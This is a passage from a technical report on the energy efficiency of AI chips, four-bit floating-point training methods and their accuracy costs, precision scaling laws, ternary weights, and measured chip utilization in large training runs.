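An experimental NVIDIA chip closes part of this gap using present-day manufacturing. Dally reports 95.6 trillion four-bit operations per joule for a small test chip on a 5-nanometer process, more than ten times Blackwell's figure and about 1/50 of the estimated limit. Half of the input values were zero, which saves energy, and the chip ran at only 0.46 volts. Its clock runs at 152 megahertz at that voltage and 1,760 megahertz at 1.05 volts, so matching its top speed at the lowest voltage would take nearly 12 times as many circuits. Such a design uses less electricity but far more silicon. When Ho and colleagues wrote their paper, an H100 sold for $30,000 and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000, so buying more silicon to save electricity made little economic sense.

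### Arithmetic and data movement

The 207-fold gap is between the energy use of a whole chip and the limit for an arithmetic unit. The H100's 700 watts also power its memory and long-distance wiring, whereas the limit covers only transistors and the short wires between them. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation at its peak, while Ho and colleagues give about 0.15 picojoules as a typical figure for a 16-bit operation on a modern chip. Measured from 0.15 picojoules, the gap to the 16-bit limit is only about 44-fold.

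Better arithmetic circuits would therefore do little by themselves. If these figures are right, arithmetic accounts for about a fifth of the H100's energy at peak, and cutting it to zero would make the chip only about 1.3 times as efficient. The rest goes mostly to moving data, and reading one 16-bit number from main memory takes as much energy as roughly 500 operations. Lower voltage and capacitance would also reduce the energy used by long wires, but smaller transistors would not shorten the distance to memory. Approaching the 200-fold figure for a whole chip would require nearly eliminating long-distance data movement. The model assumes this reduction but does not include a way to achieve it.

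### Beyond the CMOS limit

Landauer's minimum is far below the CMOS estimate. If each of the 30 switches in a minimal four-bit multiplier released only kT ln 2 of energy, and the wires used none, a chip could perform about 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 2,500 times the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Even that isn't an absolute limit, because Landauer's principle applies only when a computer erases information.

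Reversible computing avoids erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backward. Its usual form in electronics is adiabatic logic, which charges and discharges circuits gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply instead of releasing it as heat. Slower switching wastes less energy, so saving more energy means running the circuits more slowly. Ho and colleagues exclude the approach because designers would have to rework chips substantially to control differences in signal delay. They refer readers to a 2020 design for fully adiabatic circuits in ordinary CMOS, but don't assess whether it is practical.

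Engineers have demonstrated a more limited way of reusing charge, and Dally cites on-chip wires, built on a 16-nanometer process in 2016, that recycle it between signals. He credits this kind of circuit with a fourfold energy saving in on-chip communication. These circuits still erase information and waste part of the charge, so they move chips closer to the CMOS limit but not beyond it.

Analog computing represents numbers as continuous quantities, such as voltages or currents, and can add many products by joining their currents on one wire. Some designs do this inside the memory that holds the weights, which avoids moving them. But noise disturbs the results, and converting them back to digital numbers takes energy that rises with the precision required. In 2022 Dally, who works for a company that sells digital chips, dismissed both analog and optical computing as "not competitive", citing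 a study of how analog errors affect neural networks. Since then, networks that tolerate four-bit numbers have reduced the precision an analog circuit must reach, but they have also reduced the energy used by the digital circuits it competes with.

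## How four-bit training works and what it costs

In 2026, NVIDIA used its four-bit training method on a model with 550 billion weights. The method adds work and slightly worsens the model, so the net gain is smaller than one would expect from the peak figures.

### Floating-point numbers and FP4

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa selects a point between that power and the next:

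value = ± 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa)

The bias is a constant that allows negative powers, and the mantissa is a fraction between 0 and 1. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. E4M3, a common FP8 format, has four and three. FP4 has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which leaves only these values:

0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6

(Zero and 0.5 follow a special rule for the lowest exponent.)

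To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas, each with its leading 1. The mantissas need 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products in BF16, 16 in E4M3 and 4 in FP4, so a four-bit multiplier is much smaller and uses less energy. Memory and links also carry about twice as many four-bit numbers per second as eight-bit ones. Other parts of the circuit shrink less. Blackwell's tensor cores still add the products in higher precision, which helps explain why peak throughput only doubles from FP8 to FP4 on the GB200.

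### Block scaling

The numbers in a network span a far wider range than 0.5 to 6. Block scaling handles this by dividing each small group of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding them to FP4. The chip stores the scale factor with the group and multiplies by it afterward. Blackwell supports two four-bit formats that use block scaling.

| | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 16 | 32 |
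| Format of the block's scale | E4M3 | Power of two, in eight bits |
| Second scale for the whole matrix | Yes, in FP32 | No |
| Bits per number, with block scales | 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 | 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 |

MXFP8, the eight-bit format with the same block size as MXFP4, uses 8.25 bits per number. Moving from MXFP8 to NVFP4 therefore reduces storage by a factor of 1.8, slightly less than the nominal 2.

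For example, if a block contains 0.2, −0.9, 1.7 and 3.3, the ideal scale is 3.3/6 = 0.55, which maps the largest number to 6, the top of the FP4 range. Without its second scale, NVFP4 would use 0.5625, the nearest E4M3 value. MXFP4's scale must be a power of two, and NVIDIA usually rounds up to avoid cutting off the largest numbers, which gives a scale of 1.

| Original | FP4 code in NVFP4 | Restored value | FP4 code in MXFP4 | Restored value |
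|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.84 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.7 | 3 | 1.69 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.3 | 6 | 3.38 | 3 | 3 |

The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.06 in NVFP4 and 0.21 in MXFP4. This block is close to the worst case for MXFP4, because its largest number is just above 3, which leaves the codes 4 and 6 unused. If the largest number were 6, both formats would use a scale of 1 and round identically.

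*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares NVFP4 and MXFP4 on a model with eight billion weights, trained on one trillion tokens. Loss is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The final loss was about 1.5 percent higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. Training with MXFP4 took 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

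### NVIDIA's training recipe

Each linear layer takes three matrix multiplications per training step. The forward pass multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradients by the weights to carry the error back to earlier layers, and by the inputs to work out how each weight should change. NVIDIA's recipe runs all three multiplications in NVFP4 for most linear layers. It keeps the master copy of the weights in FP32 and runs the attention calculation itself in BF16 or FP32. Four measures make this work.

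The first is to leave about 15 percent of the linear layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network. The final layers need more range and precision than FP4 offers, and their weight gradients have the largest errors. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, keeping the last four blocks in BF16 was enough for training to converge, but keeping the first four in BF16 was not.

Random Hadamard transforms deal with outliers. One very large number in a block forces up the scale, and the small numbers around it round to zero. The transform replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of them, which spreads the outlier across the group. With four numbers, for instance, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying it to both matrices leaves their product unchanged apart from rounding, because the transform H satisfies HHᵀ = I:

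(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

Without random sign flips, outliers that happen to match the pattern of H would remain after the transform. NVIDIA applies the transform to groups of 16 numbers, and only in the multiplication that produces weight gradients. Using it in the other two multiplications made the 1.2-billion-weight model worse.

NVIDIA uses two-dimensional scaling, which gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so that each weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. The backward pass reads the weight matrix along its columns instead of its rows, so ordinary blocks of 16 weights would group the weights differently and round the same weight to two different values. The gradients would then be computed for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

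Stochastic rounding removes a bias from the gradients. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.25 into 2, and such errors can accumulate over many steps. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is correct. But it makes individual errors larger, and training diverged when NVIDIA also rounded weights or inputs this way.

### How much accuracy four-bit training loses

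NVIDIA tested the full recipe by training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and comparing it with the same model trained in FP8. The four-bit model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent near the end, when the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) was falling. Test scores differed little. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the four-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The four-bit model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it scored 56.7 percent against 59.5, a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise. Removing any one of the four measures partway through training raised the loss.

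*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared this recipe with newer techniques on two models, each trained on up to one trillion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with eight billion weights, and the second was a mixture of experts with 30 billion, of which about three billion are active for each token. The best combination uses a more accurate form of unbiased rounding, larger Hadamard transforms in both backward multiplications, and a choice between two scales for each block of weights or inputs. It also replaces two-dimensional scaling with finer blocks. The final loss was less than 1.2 percent above BF16 for the first model and less than 0.81 percent above it for the second. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's recipe. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.1 percent, so the improvements in loss are probably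 real, but most changes in test scores were within the noise.

The higher-precision layers were still necessary, because even the improved recipe diverged on the eight-billion-weight model after more than 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used four bits. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes doesn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often look better at first. Short tests can therefore reveal a recipe that fails badly but can't identify the most accurate one.

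This finding matters for the most detailed speed measurements, which come from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026). Hu trained an eight-billion-weight Llama-type model on 160 billion tokens, using ten four-bit recipes and a BF16 baseline. Several recipes use fused kernels, which are GPU programs that combine steps so that intermediate results need fewer trips to memory. The table shows five of the ten recipes, with speeds measured on GB200s.

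| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Final loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | – |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software, all blocks | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| NVFP4, fused kernels | 32,500 | 1.73 | 2.69% |
| MXFP4, fused kernels, Hadamard transform | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |
| MXFP4, fused kernels, no Hadamard transform | 37,900 | 2.01 | 6.53% |

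The six most accurate recipes ended with a loss 0.87 to 2.88 percent above BF16's, and the other four ended 4.0 to 6.5 percent above it. In MXFP4, adding the Hadamard transform slowed training by less than 2 percent and removed two-thirds of the excess loss. MXFP4 also did better than NVFP4 on fused kernels, in contrast to NVIDIA's comparison. But the recipes differ in more than the format, and Hu ran each only once. The runs also stopped at 160 billion tokens, near the point where rankings begin to settle and before the fully four-bit model of Agrusa and colleagues diverged. They kept the learning rate constant, so they missed the final phase in which the gap widened in NVIDIA's tests.

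### Large models trained in four bits

NVIDIA used NVFP4 for two large open models in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. Training remained stable, but some gradients became too small for FP4 and rounded to zero. By the end, 7 percent of the weights had zero gradients. In tests on a smaller model, four-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 training.

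*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports on the 550-billion-weight model, which has 55 billion active weights and trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA says this is, to its knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training. The team had no full BF16 run for comparison, so it copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the copies' losses with those of the NVFP4 run. The average gap was below 0.4 percent. This probably understates how much four-bit training raises the loss, because each copy started from weights produced by four-bit training.

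The run also diverged twice. The first divergence came after about eight trillion tokens. Engineers had been accumulating some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time, and switching back to FP32 fixed the problem. They never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching the whole network to BF16 did not fix it, so four-bit arithmetic was not driving it at that point. Earlier four-bit training could still have contributed, because unusual spikes in the network's internal values had begun trillions of tokens before. NVIDIA went back to an earlier copy of the network, lowered the learning rate sooner and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

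### The net gain over FP8

On the GB200, the starting point is a doubling of peak throughput. Suppose 15 percent of the work in the linear layers stays in BF16, which runs at half the FP8 rate. Relative to a run entirely in FP8, these layers then take

0.85 / 2 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.725

of the time, a speedup of 1.38. If the sensitive layers stay in FP8 instead, the speedup is 1.74. Both figures are optimistic for NVIDIA's large models, which also keep attention projections and several other parts in higher precision.

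The recipe adds little arithmetic. In the widest layers of the 12-billion-weight model, the Hadamard transforms add about 0.4 percent to the operations in the matrix multiplication. Moving data adds more overhead, because NVFP4's second scale depends on the largest number in the whole matrix, so the chip must read the matrix once to find that number and again to convert it. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training*, simulated thousands of combinations of techniques and found that Hadamard transforms, matrix-wide scaling and stochastic rounding together gave the best results for their overhead. More elaborate gradient corrections rarely helped enough to justify their overhead.

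The rest of a training step does not speed up, which is why a fourfold rise in peak over BF16 gave only a 1.44-fold speedup in Hu's most accurate run. Hu did not time FP8, but the results allow a rough estimate. At peak, a matrix multiplication takes a quarter of its BF16 time in FP4 and half in FP8, so FP8 should save about two-thirds as much time as FP4. The most accurate run took 69 percent of the BF16 time, so FP8 would take about 80 percent, which would make FP4 1.15 times as fast as FP8.

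The same calculation gives 1.33 for MXFP4 with fused kernels and the Hadamard transform. That is probably too high, because fused kernels would speed up FP8 as well. The GB300's higher FP4 peak would raise the estimate of 1.15 only to about 1.2. A model that spends more time in large matrix multiplications would gain more.

| Basis of comparison on the GB200 | FP4 speed relative to FP8 |
|---|---|
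| Peak throughput | 2 |
| Linear layers, 15 percent of the work in FP8 | 1.74 |
| Linear layers, 15 percent of the work in BF16 | 1.38 |
| Whole training step, estimated from Hu's runs | 1.15 to 1.33 |

None of these figures accounts for the loss in accuracy. In NVIDIA's comparison of formats, closing a gap of one percentage point in loss took 36 percent more tokens. At that rate, a gap of 0.4 percent would require about 13 percent more training, canceling nearly all of a 1.15-fold speedup. A gap of 1.5 percent would require almost 60 percent more, making FP4 slower than FP8 overall. The rate comes from a single small model, and scaling laws that include precision are a more systematic way to estimate it.

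A laboratory can narrow the gap in loss by finishing the run in higher precision. When NVIDIA switched the forward pass of its 12-billion-weight model to BF16 for the last 18 percent of training, the gap fell from 1.5 to 0.5 percent. About 6 percent of the computation then ran in BF16, which would lower the speedup in the linear layers from 1.38-fold to about 1.25-fold. But a lower loss may not make the model more useful. When NVIDIA tried a late switch to eight bits on Nemotron 3 Super, the loss improved but no test score showed a lasting gain, so it kept the model in NVFP4 to the end. If test scores are the better guide, most of the 1.15-fold to 1.33-fold speedup is a real gain.

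## Whether number formats below four bits are useful

The last section used a single small model to estimate how much extra training makes up for a higher loss. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) fitted a general rule to 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion weights and up to 26 billion tokens. Their rule puts the best precision for training at seven or eight bits. Better training methods have since lowered that to about four. The losses from two-bit arithmetic still outweigh the gains, but the gains from storing weights in two bits almost offset the losses.

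### Low precision as a loss of weights

A common scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and training tokens D:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The other letters are fitted constants. Kumar and colleagues treat a low-precision model as if it had fewer weights, so they replace N with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

The three P values are the bits used for the weights, for the activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next) and for the key-value cache. Each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. The fitted version also shifts each exponent by a constant. Inserting the published constants gives these shares of the weights:

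| Bits | Weights only | Activations only | Key-value cache only | All three | All three, per bit (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.8 |

Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits allows twice as many weights or tokens for the same compute. The best precision is then the one with the most effective weights per bit (last column), whatever the compute budget. With these constants, it is about seven bits. A model trained in four bits would need about five times as many weights to match one trained in 16. Kumar and colleagues warn that going below four bits would require disproportionately larger models. When they trained with activations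 or the cache at three bits, many runs diverged.

Most of the four-bit penalty comes from the activations. Part of that activation penalty arises because the experiment used a single scale factor for each activation matrix, while NVFP4 uses one for every 16 numbers. Kumar and colleagues also used integer formats and rounded only in the forward pass. However, they checked the prediction on floating-point models with up to 1.6 billion weights, and the best precision was again close to seven or eight bits.

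The formula's shape is less certain than its fit suggests. The formula explained 82 percent of the variation in loss on held-out runs, but other formulas that Kumar and colleagues tried explained 71 to 84 percent. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) says low-precision scaling is still understood mostly empirically.

### A law for floating-point formats

Researchers at Tencent and several universities found that this formula fits low-bit floating-point training poorly. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) uses 366 runs to fit a separate penalty, which it adds to the ordinary loss:

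penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂(block size) / (γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^δ × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^ν)

This penalty grows with the amount of training data and is smaller for larger models. Beyond a critical number of tokens, the penalty grows faster than the benefit of more data, so further training makes the model worse. For a model with one billion weights, this point is 27 trillion tokens in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4, according to the formula.

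The four-bit limit looks too pessimistic for current methods. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on about 830 tokens per weight, twice the ratio in that example, and the final loss was still close to that of FP8 training. NVIDIA's recipe uses small blocks and keeps some layers in higher precision, both of which would raise the limit.

Under the law, the best precision for training budgets between 10²¹ and 10³¹ operations is between four and eight bits, and it rises with the budget. However, the experiments rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPUs need both inputs in the same precision to multiply faster, so a format that looks good under this law may do worse when both inputs are rounded to gain that speed.

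*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) also predicts that the best precision rises with the budget. Its formula separates the loss of capacity from the errors that rounding adds to training. Its squared prediction error is up to 11 times lower than that of existing laws. If this trend holds, the largest training runs would benefit least from very narrow formats.

### Why better training methods change the constants

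A format's effective share of weights depends on the training method as well as the number of bits. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 30 million to 800 million weights on 100 tokens per weight, using the same low precision for weights and activations.

| Bits | Effective share of weights | Share per bit (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
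| 4 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Four bits is the best precision here. The constants from Kumar and colleagues give only 0.23 for four-bit weights and activations, a third of what QuEST achieved.

QuEST reduced the damage with two changes. First, it applies Hadamard transforms to the weights and activations, which bring their values close to a normal distribution, and then chooses the scale that minimizes the average squared error instead of one that covers the largest number. Second, it ignores gradients for values with unusually large rounding errors, because those gradients are the least reliable. It still runs the backward pass in 16 bits, so the table doesn't cover training entirely in low precision.

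Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, extended the approach to the backward pass. They assume that rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of weights, while rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data. All four methods below use the same format, MXFP4, but their constants differ widely. (The last row comes from a separate fit.)

| Method | Effective share of weights | Effective share of data |
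|---|---|---|
| Stochastic rounding | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Rounding to the nearest value | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| QuEST's rounding | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Quartet | 0.64 | 0.94 |

QuEST's rounding has the smallest errors, but those errors bias the gradients. Quartet therefore uses QuEST's rounding in the forward pass and stochastic rounding in the backward pass.

Whether FP4 beats FP8 then depends on the ratio of data to weights. Castro and colleagues compare models that cost the same to train and to run. If FP4 is twice as fast, the FP4 model can have twice as many weights as the FP8 model, which are worth 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 times as many. Both models see the same number of tokens, but in FP4 these are worth only 0.94 times as many. The trade helps a model with plenty of data for its size, because its loss is limited mainly by its number of weights. Castro and colleagues find that the popular open model families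 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were trained on enough data for FP4 to be the better choice.

Kumar and colleagues instead recommend higher precision for models trained on a lot of data. They hold the number of weights fixed, so their comparison does not include a larger four-bit model that uses the saved computation.

The result also depends on the speedup. If only training time matters and a laboratory can choose the number of both weights and tokens, Quartet must run at least 1/(0.64 × 0.94) = 1.66 times as fast as FP8 to break even. Castro and colleagues measured speedups of up to about 1.8 for the main blocks of a network on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, but the last section's estimate for a whole training step on the GB200 was only 1.15 to 1.33. Quartet's constants come from models with 30 million weights and every linear layer in MXFP4, so NVIDIA's more careful recipe probably breaks even at a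 lower speedup.

### The case for two-bit and ternary weights

A ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale factor that many weights share. It carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Veldanda (2026), in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, credits the model BitNet b1.58 with popularizing the idea. Ternary weights are attractive because multiplying by one requires only adding, subtracting or skipping a number, and because they take up to 20 times less memory than 32-bit weights. Smaller weights also speed up decode when a chip serves few users at once.

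Supporters argue that ternary models mainly need more training. Veldanda summarizes two larger projects that support this. Spectra trained ternary models with up to 3.9 billion weights and found that they benefit more from extra data than from extra weights. ParetoQ compared one-bit to four-bit weights in models with up to eight billion weights. It got better results by training in full precision for about 90 percent of the budget before switching to low precision.

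Low precision is also easier to use for weights than for activations. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, two bits gave the best accuracy for a given model size, and one bit was competitive with three. Rounding only the weights doesn't speed up training, because the multiplications still run in high precision, but it makes the finished model smaller. Other methods may reduce the loss further. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), for example, uses k-means clustering to place the few permitted values where the weights are concentrated, instead of spacing them evenly.

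Veldanda's own experiments show how easily the training recipe can change the result of such comparisons. In models with only 60,000 weights, ternary training raised the loss by 5 percent in one transformer and by 28 percent in a recurrent network, but the transformer kept 22 percent of its weights in full precision and the recurrent network less than 2 percent. Switching to ternary weights for the last tenth of training worked better than using them throughout, but only with a learning rate about ten times the original peak. At a conventional rate, switching late did 15 percent worse.

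### How much ternary models know

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) argue in *Linger and Lose* that loss is the wrong measure for ternary models. They trained small models on synthetic biographies containing facts such as a person's birth date and employer, and gave each model more facts than it could store. Because they knew how much information the biographies contained, they could calculate how many bits of it each model had learned per weight.

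With a standard training schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, the ternary models learned far less than 16-bit models of the same size. Their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose much less.

| Weights | Rise in perplexity | Knowledge gap, standard schedule | Knowledge gap, short final cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.39× | 2.7× | – |
| 10 million | 1.41× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
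| 25 million | 1.58× | 11× | 4.2× |
| 50 million | 2.88× | 17× | 4.0× |

Most of the 17-fold gap comes from an instability in training. The larger ternary models first learned the facts, but their measured knowledge collapsed as the learning rate fell. Keeping the learning rate high until the last tenth of training reduced the gap to about fourfold at every size tested.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the month of birth, which the models never learned to predict. The output weights for the 12 months kept growing, so the models made extremely confident wrong predictions. The collapse disappeared when the month could be inferred from the person's first name and returned when a random tag replaced the birth date. The models' other predictions did not change. Because the measure sums the loss over all six attributes, confident wrong predictions of the month can cancel out facts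 that a model still knows. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge was actually lost.

The 17-fold figure shouldn't be applied to large models, because it comes from three ternary runs on artificial text, and nobody has shown that ordinary text triggers the same collapse. NVIDIA's largest four-bit model also has 11,000 times as many weights as the models in those runs. The fourfold gap is more likely to hold for large models, because a formula that Kumar and colleagues fitted to ordinary web text also predicts that ternary weights are worth about a quarter as much as 16-bit ones. That prediction is an extrapolation, since their runs used at least three bits.

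A fourfold loss of knowledge may be worthwhile if the weights take a tenth of the space, so it is fairer to compare formats by knowledge per bit than by knowledge per weight. These results are for the 25-million-weight models, all of which used the short cooldown except the 16-bit one.

| Weight format | Knowledge per weight, bits | Knowledge per stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 0.11 |
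| Eight-bit | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| Four-bit | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| Three-bit | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Ternary | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Four bits is slightly ahead of three, and ternary weights are somewhat behind both. The true figure for ternary weights is even lower, because these models kept their input and output layers in four bits and the table ignores scale factors.

These savings require training in low precision. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded finished 16-bit models to four bits, the models kept at most a tenth of their measured knowledge, and below four bits they kept none. The loss may be specific to memorized facts, because another group rounded finished models to three bits and found them still usable on ordinary language benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding after training does more harm the more tokens per weight a model was trained on. For models trained on far more than 1,000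 tokens per weight, they estimate that the damage becomes noticeable at around five bits and dominates below that.

### Why hardware gains shrink below four bits

Moving from BF16 to FP4 already removes most of the multiplier, because it cuts the one-bit products needed for each multiplication from 64 to four. Ternary weights can remove only the remaining four.

The rest of the chip's work shrinks more slowly. The circuits that add the products still need high precision, because a sum of thousands of small numbers has many more digits than any one of them. With NVFP4's block size and eight-bit scales, scale factors also add half a bit to each number, so they take up 11 percent of the storage for four-bit numbers and 20 percent for two-bit numbers. Larger blocks would reduce this overhead but increase the rounding error.

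Four-bit software already falls short of its ideal speedup. Panferov and colleagues timed four-bit integer layers against BF16 on an RTX 4090, where the ideal gain is fourfold. Layers as large as those in a model with seven billion weights ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast, and smaller ones only 1.2 to 2.4 times. Prefill for a whole model with 800 million weights was 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Hadamard transforms and format conversions took some of the time, and using two bits would not remove them.

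To see how these effects combine, suppose a chip running at eight bits spends 20 percent of its energy on multiplication, 20 percent on addition and control, and 60 percent on moving data. Its multiplication energy falls with the square of the number of bits, its data-movement energy falls with the amount of storage, including scale factors, and its energy for addition and control stays fixed.

| Energy use | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
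|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Addition and control | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moving data | 60 | 33 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 39 |

The first halving makes the chip 1.7 times as efficient and the second 1.5 times. The net gain from each halving is its hardware gain multiplied by the change in effective weights.

| Halving | Hardware gain | Change in effective weights | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
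| 8 to 4 bits, ideal chip | 2 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 8 to 4 bits, hypothetical chip | 1.7 | 0.69 | 1.2 |
| 4 to 2 bits, ideal chip | 2 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 2 bits, hypothetical chip | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 8 to 4 bits, weight storage only | 1.8 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 4 to 2 bits, weight storage only | 1.8 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

The first four rows use QuEST's results for weights and activations, and the last two use Kumar and colleagues' constants for weights alone. Two-bit arithmetic would be a net loss even on an ideal chip. Two-bit storage roughly breaks even, and QuEST's tests with low-precision weights suggest that a better training method could make it worthwhile. But chips without two-bit circuits must expand the weights before multiplying, so two-bit storage saves only memory and bandwidth.

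### Separate floors for training, inference and stored context

Four bits is the lowest useful precision for training arithmetic, except in the layers that Agrusa and colleagues had to keep in higher precision. On an ideal chip, three-bit training would need an effective share of weights above 0.53 to beat QuEST's four-bit result, and two-bit training would need a share above 0.35. QuEST reached 0.43 with three bits and 0.16 with two. A method that passed either threshold, with a low-precision backward pass and in a model with billions of weights, would lower the minimum useful precision. But if the gap between FP4 and FP8 widened steadily in matched runs with larger budgets, as the two newer laws imply, eight bits would be the better choice for the largest models.

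Four bits is a reasonable floor for inference weights when a laboratory rounds a finished model, and two to three bits is a reasonable floor when it trains the model for low precision. Ternary weights would hold as much knowledge per stored bit as four-bit weights if they kept about 28 percent of a 16-bit model's knowledge, but they kept 24 percent in the 25-million-weight test. A similar measurement on a model with billions of weights and ordinary text would show whether that shortfall persists.

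The evidence on the key-value cache, which stores context, is thinner. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding the cache had little effect at higher precision but suddenly began to matter at about four to five bits, which is the best available estimate of the floor. Their models had at most 220 million weights in these tests and read only 1,024 tokens at a time. The team also varied the precision during training, whereas an operator would usually compress the cache of a finished model. The estimate would fall if a large model with a two-bit or three-bit cache could still retrieve details accurately from contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

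## How much of a chip's peak speed is used

Large training runs use about a fifth to a half of their chips' peak throughput, depending on the model and on how engineers calculate the share. Most of the unused throughput is hard to reach, although in theory it offers more room for improvement than narrower number formats do. Faster arithmetic units also tend to reduce the share that gets used.

### Measured utilization

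In 2024, Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43 percent for training Llama 3.1 on H100s. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) still uses that range to estimate training costs. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that tests of the largest Llama 3 model on NVIDIA's own H100 cluster reached 54 percent.

Mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-V3 using NVIDIA's open-source training software. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a real training run for Beam, Reflection AI's mixture of experts, which has 501 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token.

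| Model | Chips | Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of the format's own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, training run | about 16,000 H100s | BF16 | 376–425 | 38–43% | 38–43% |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | up to 2,304 H100s | BF16 | 534 | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | up to 2,304 H100s | FP8 | 851 | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
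| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200s | BF16 | 857 | 34% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200s | FP8 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB300s | FP8 | 1,233 | 49% | 25% |
| Beam, training run | 6,144 GB300s | BF16 | 473 | 21% | 21% |

The percentages for DeepSeek-V3 are NVIDIA's throughput divided by each chip's dense peak. Reflection divides by 2,250 TFLOP/s, the BF16 peak it gives for its version of the GB300.

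NVIDIA's benchmarks force the router to send the same number of tokens to every expert. In real training, GPUs whose experts receive fewer tokens sit idle until the others finish. This may explain part of Beam's lower figure.

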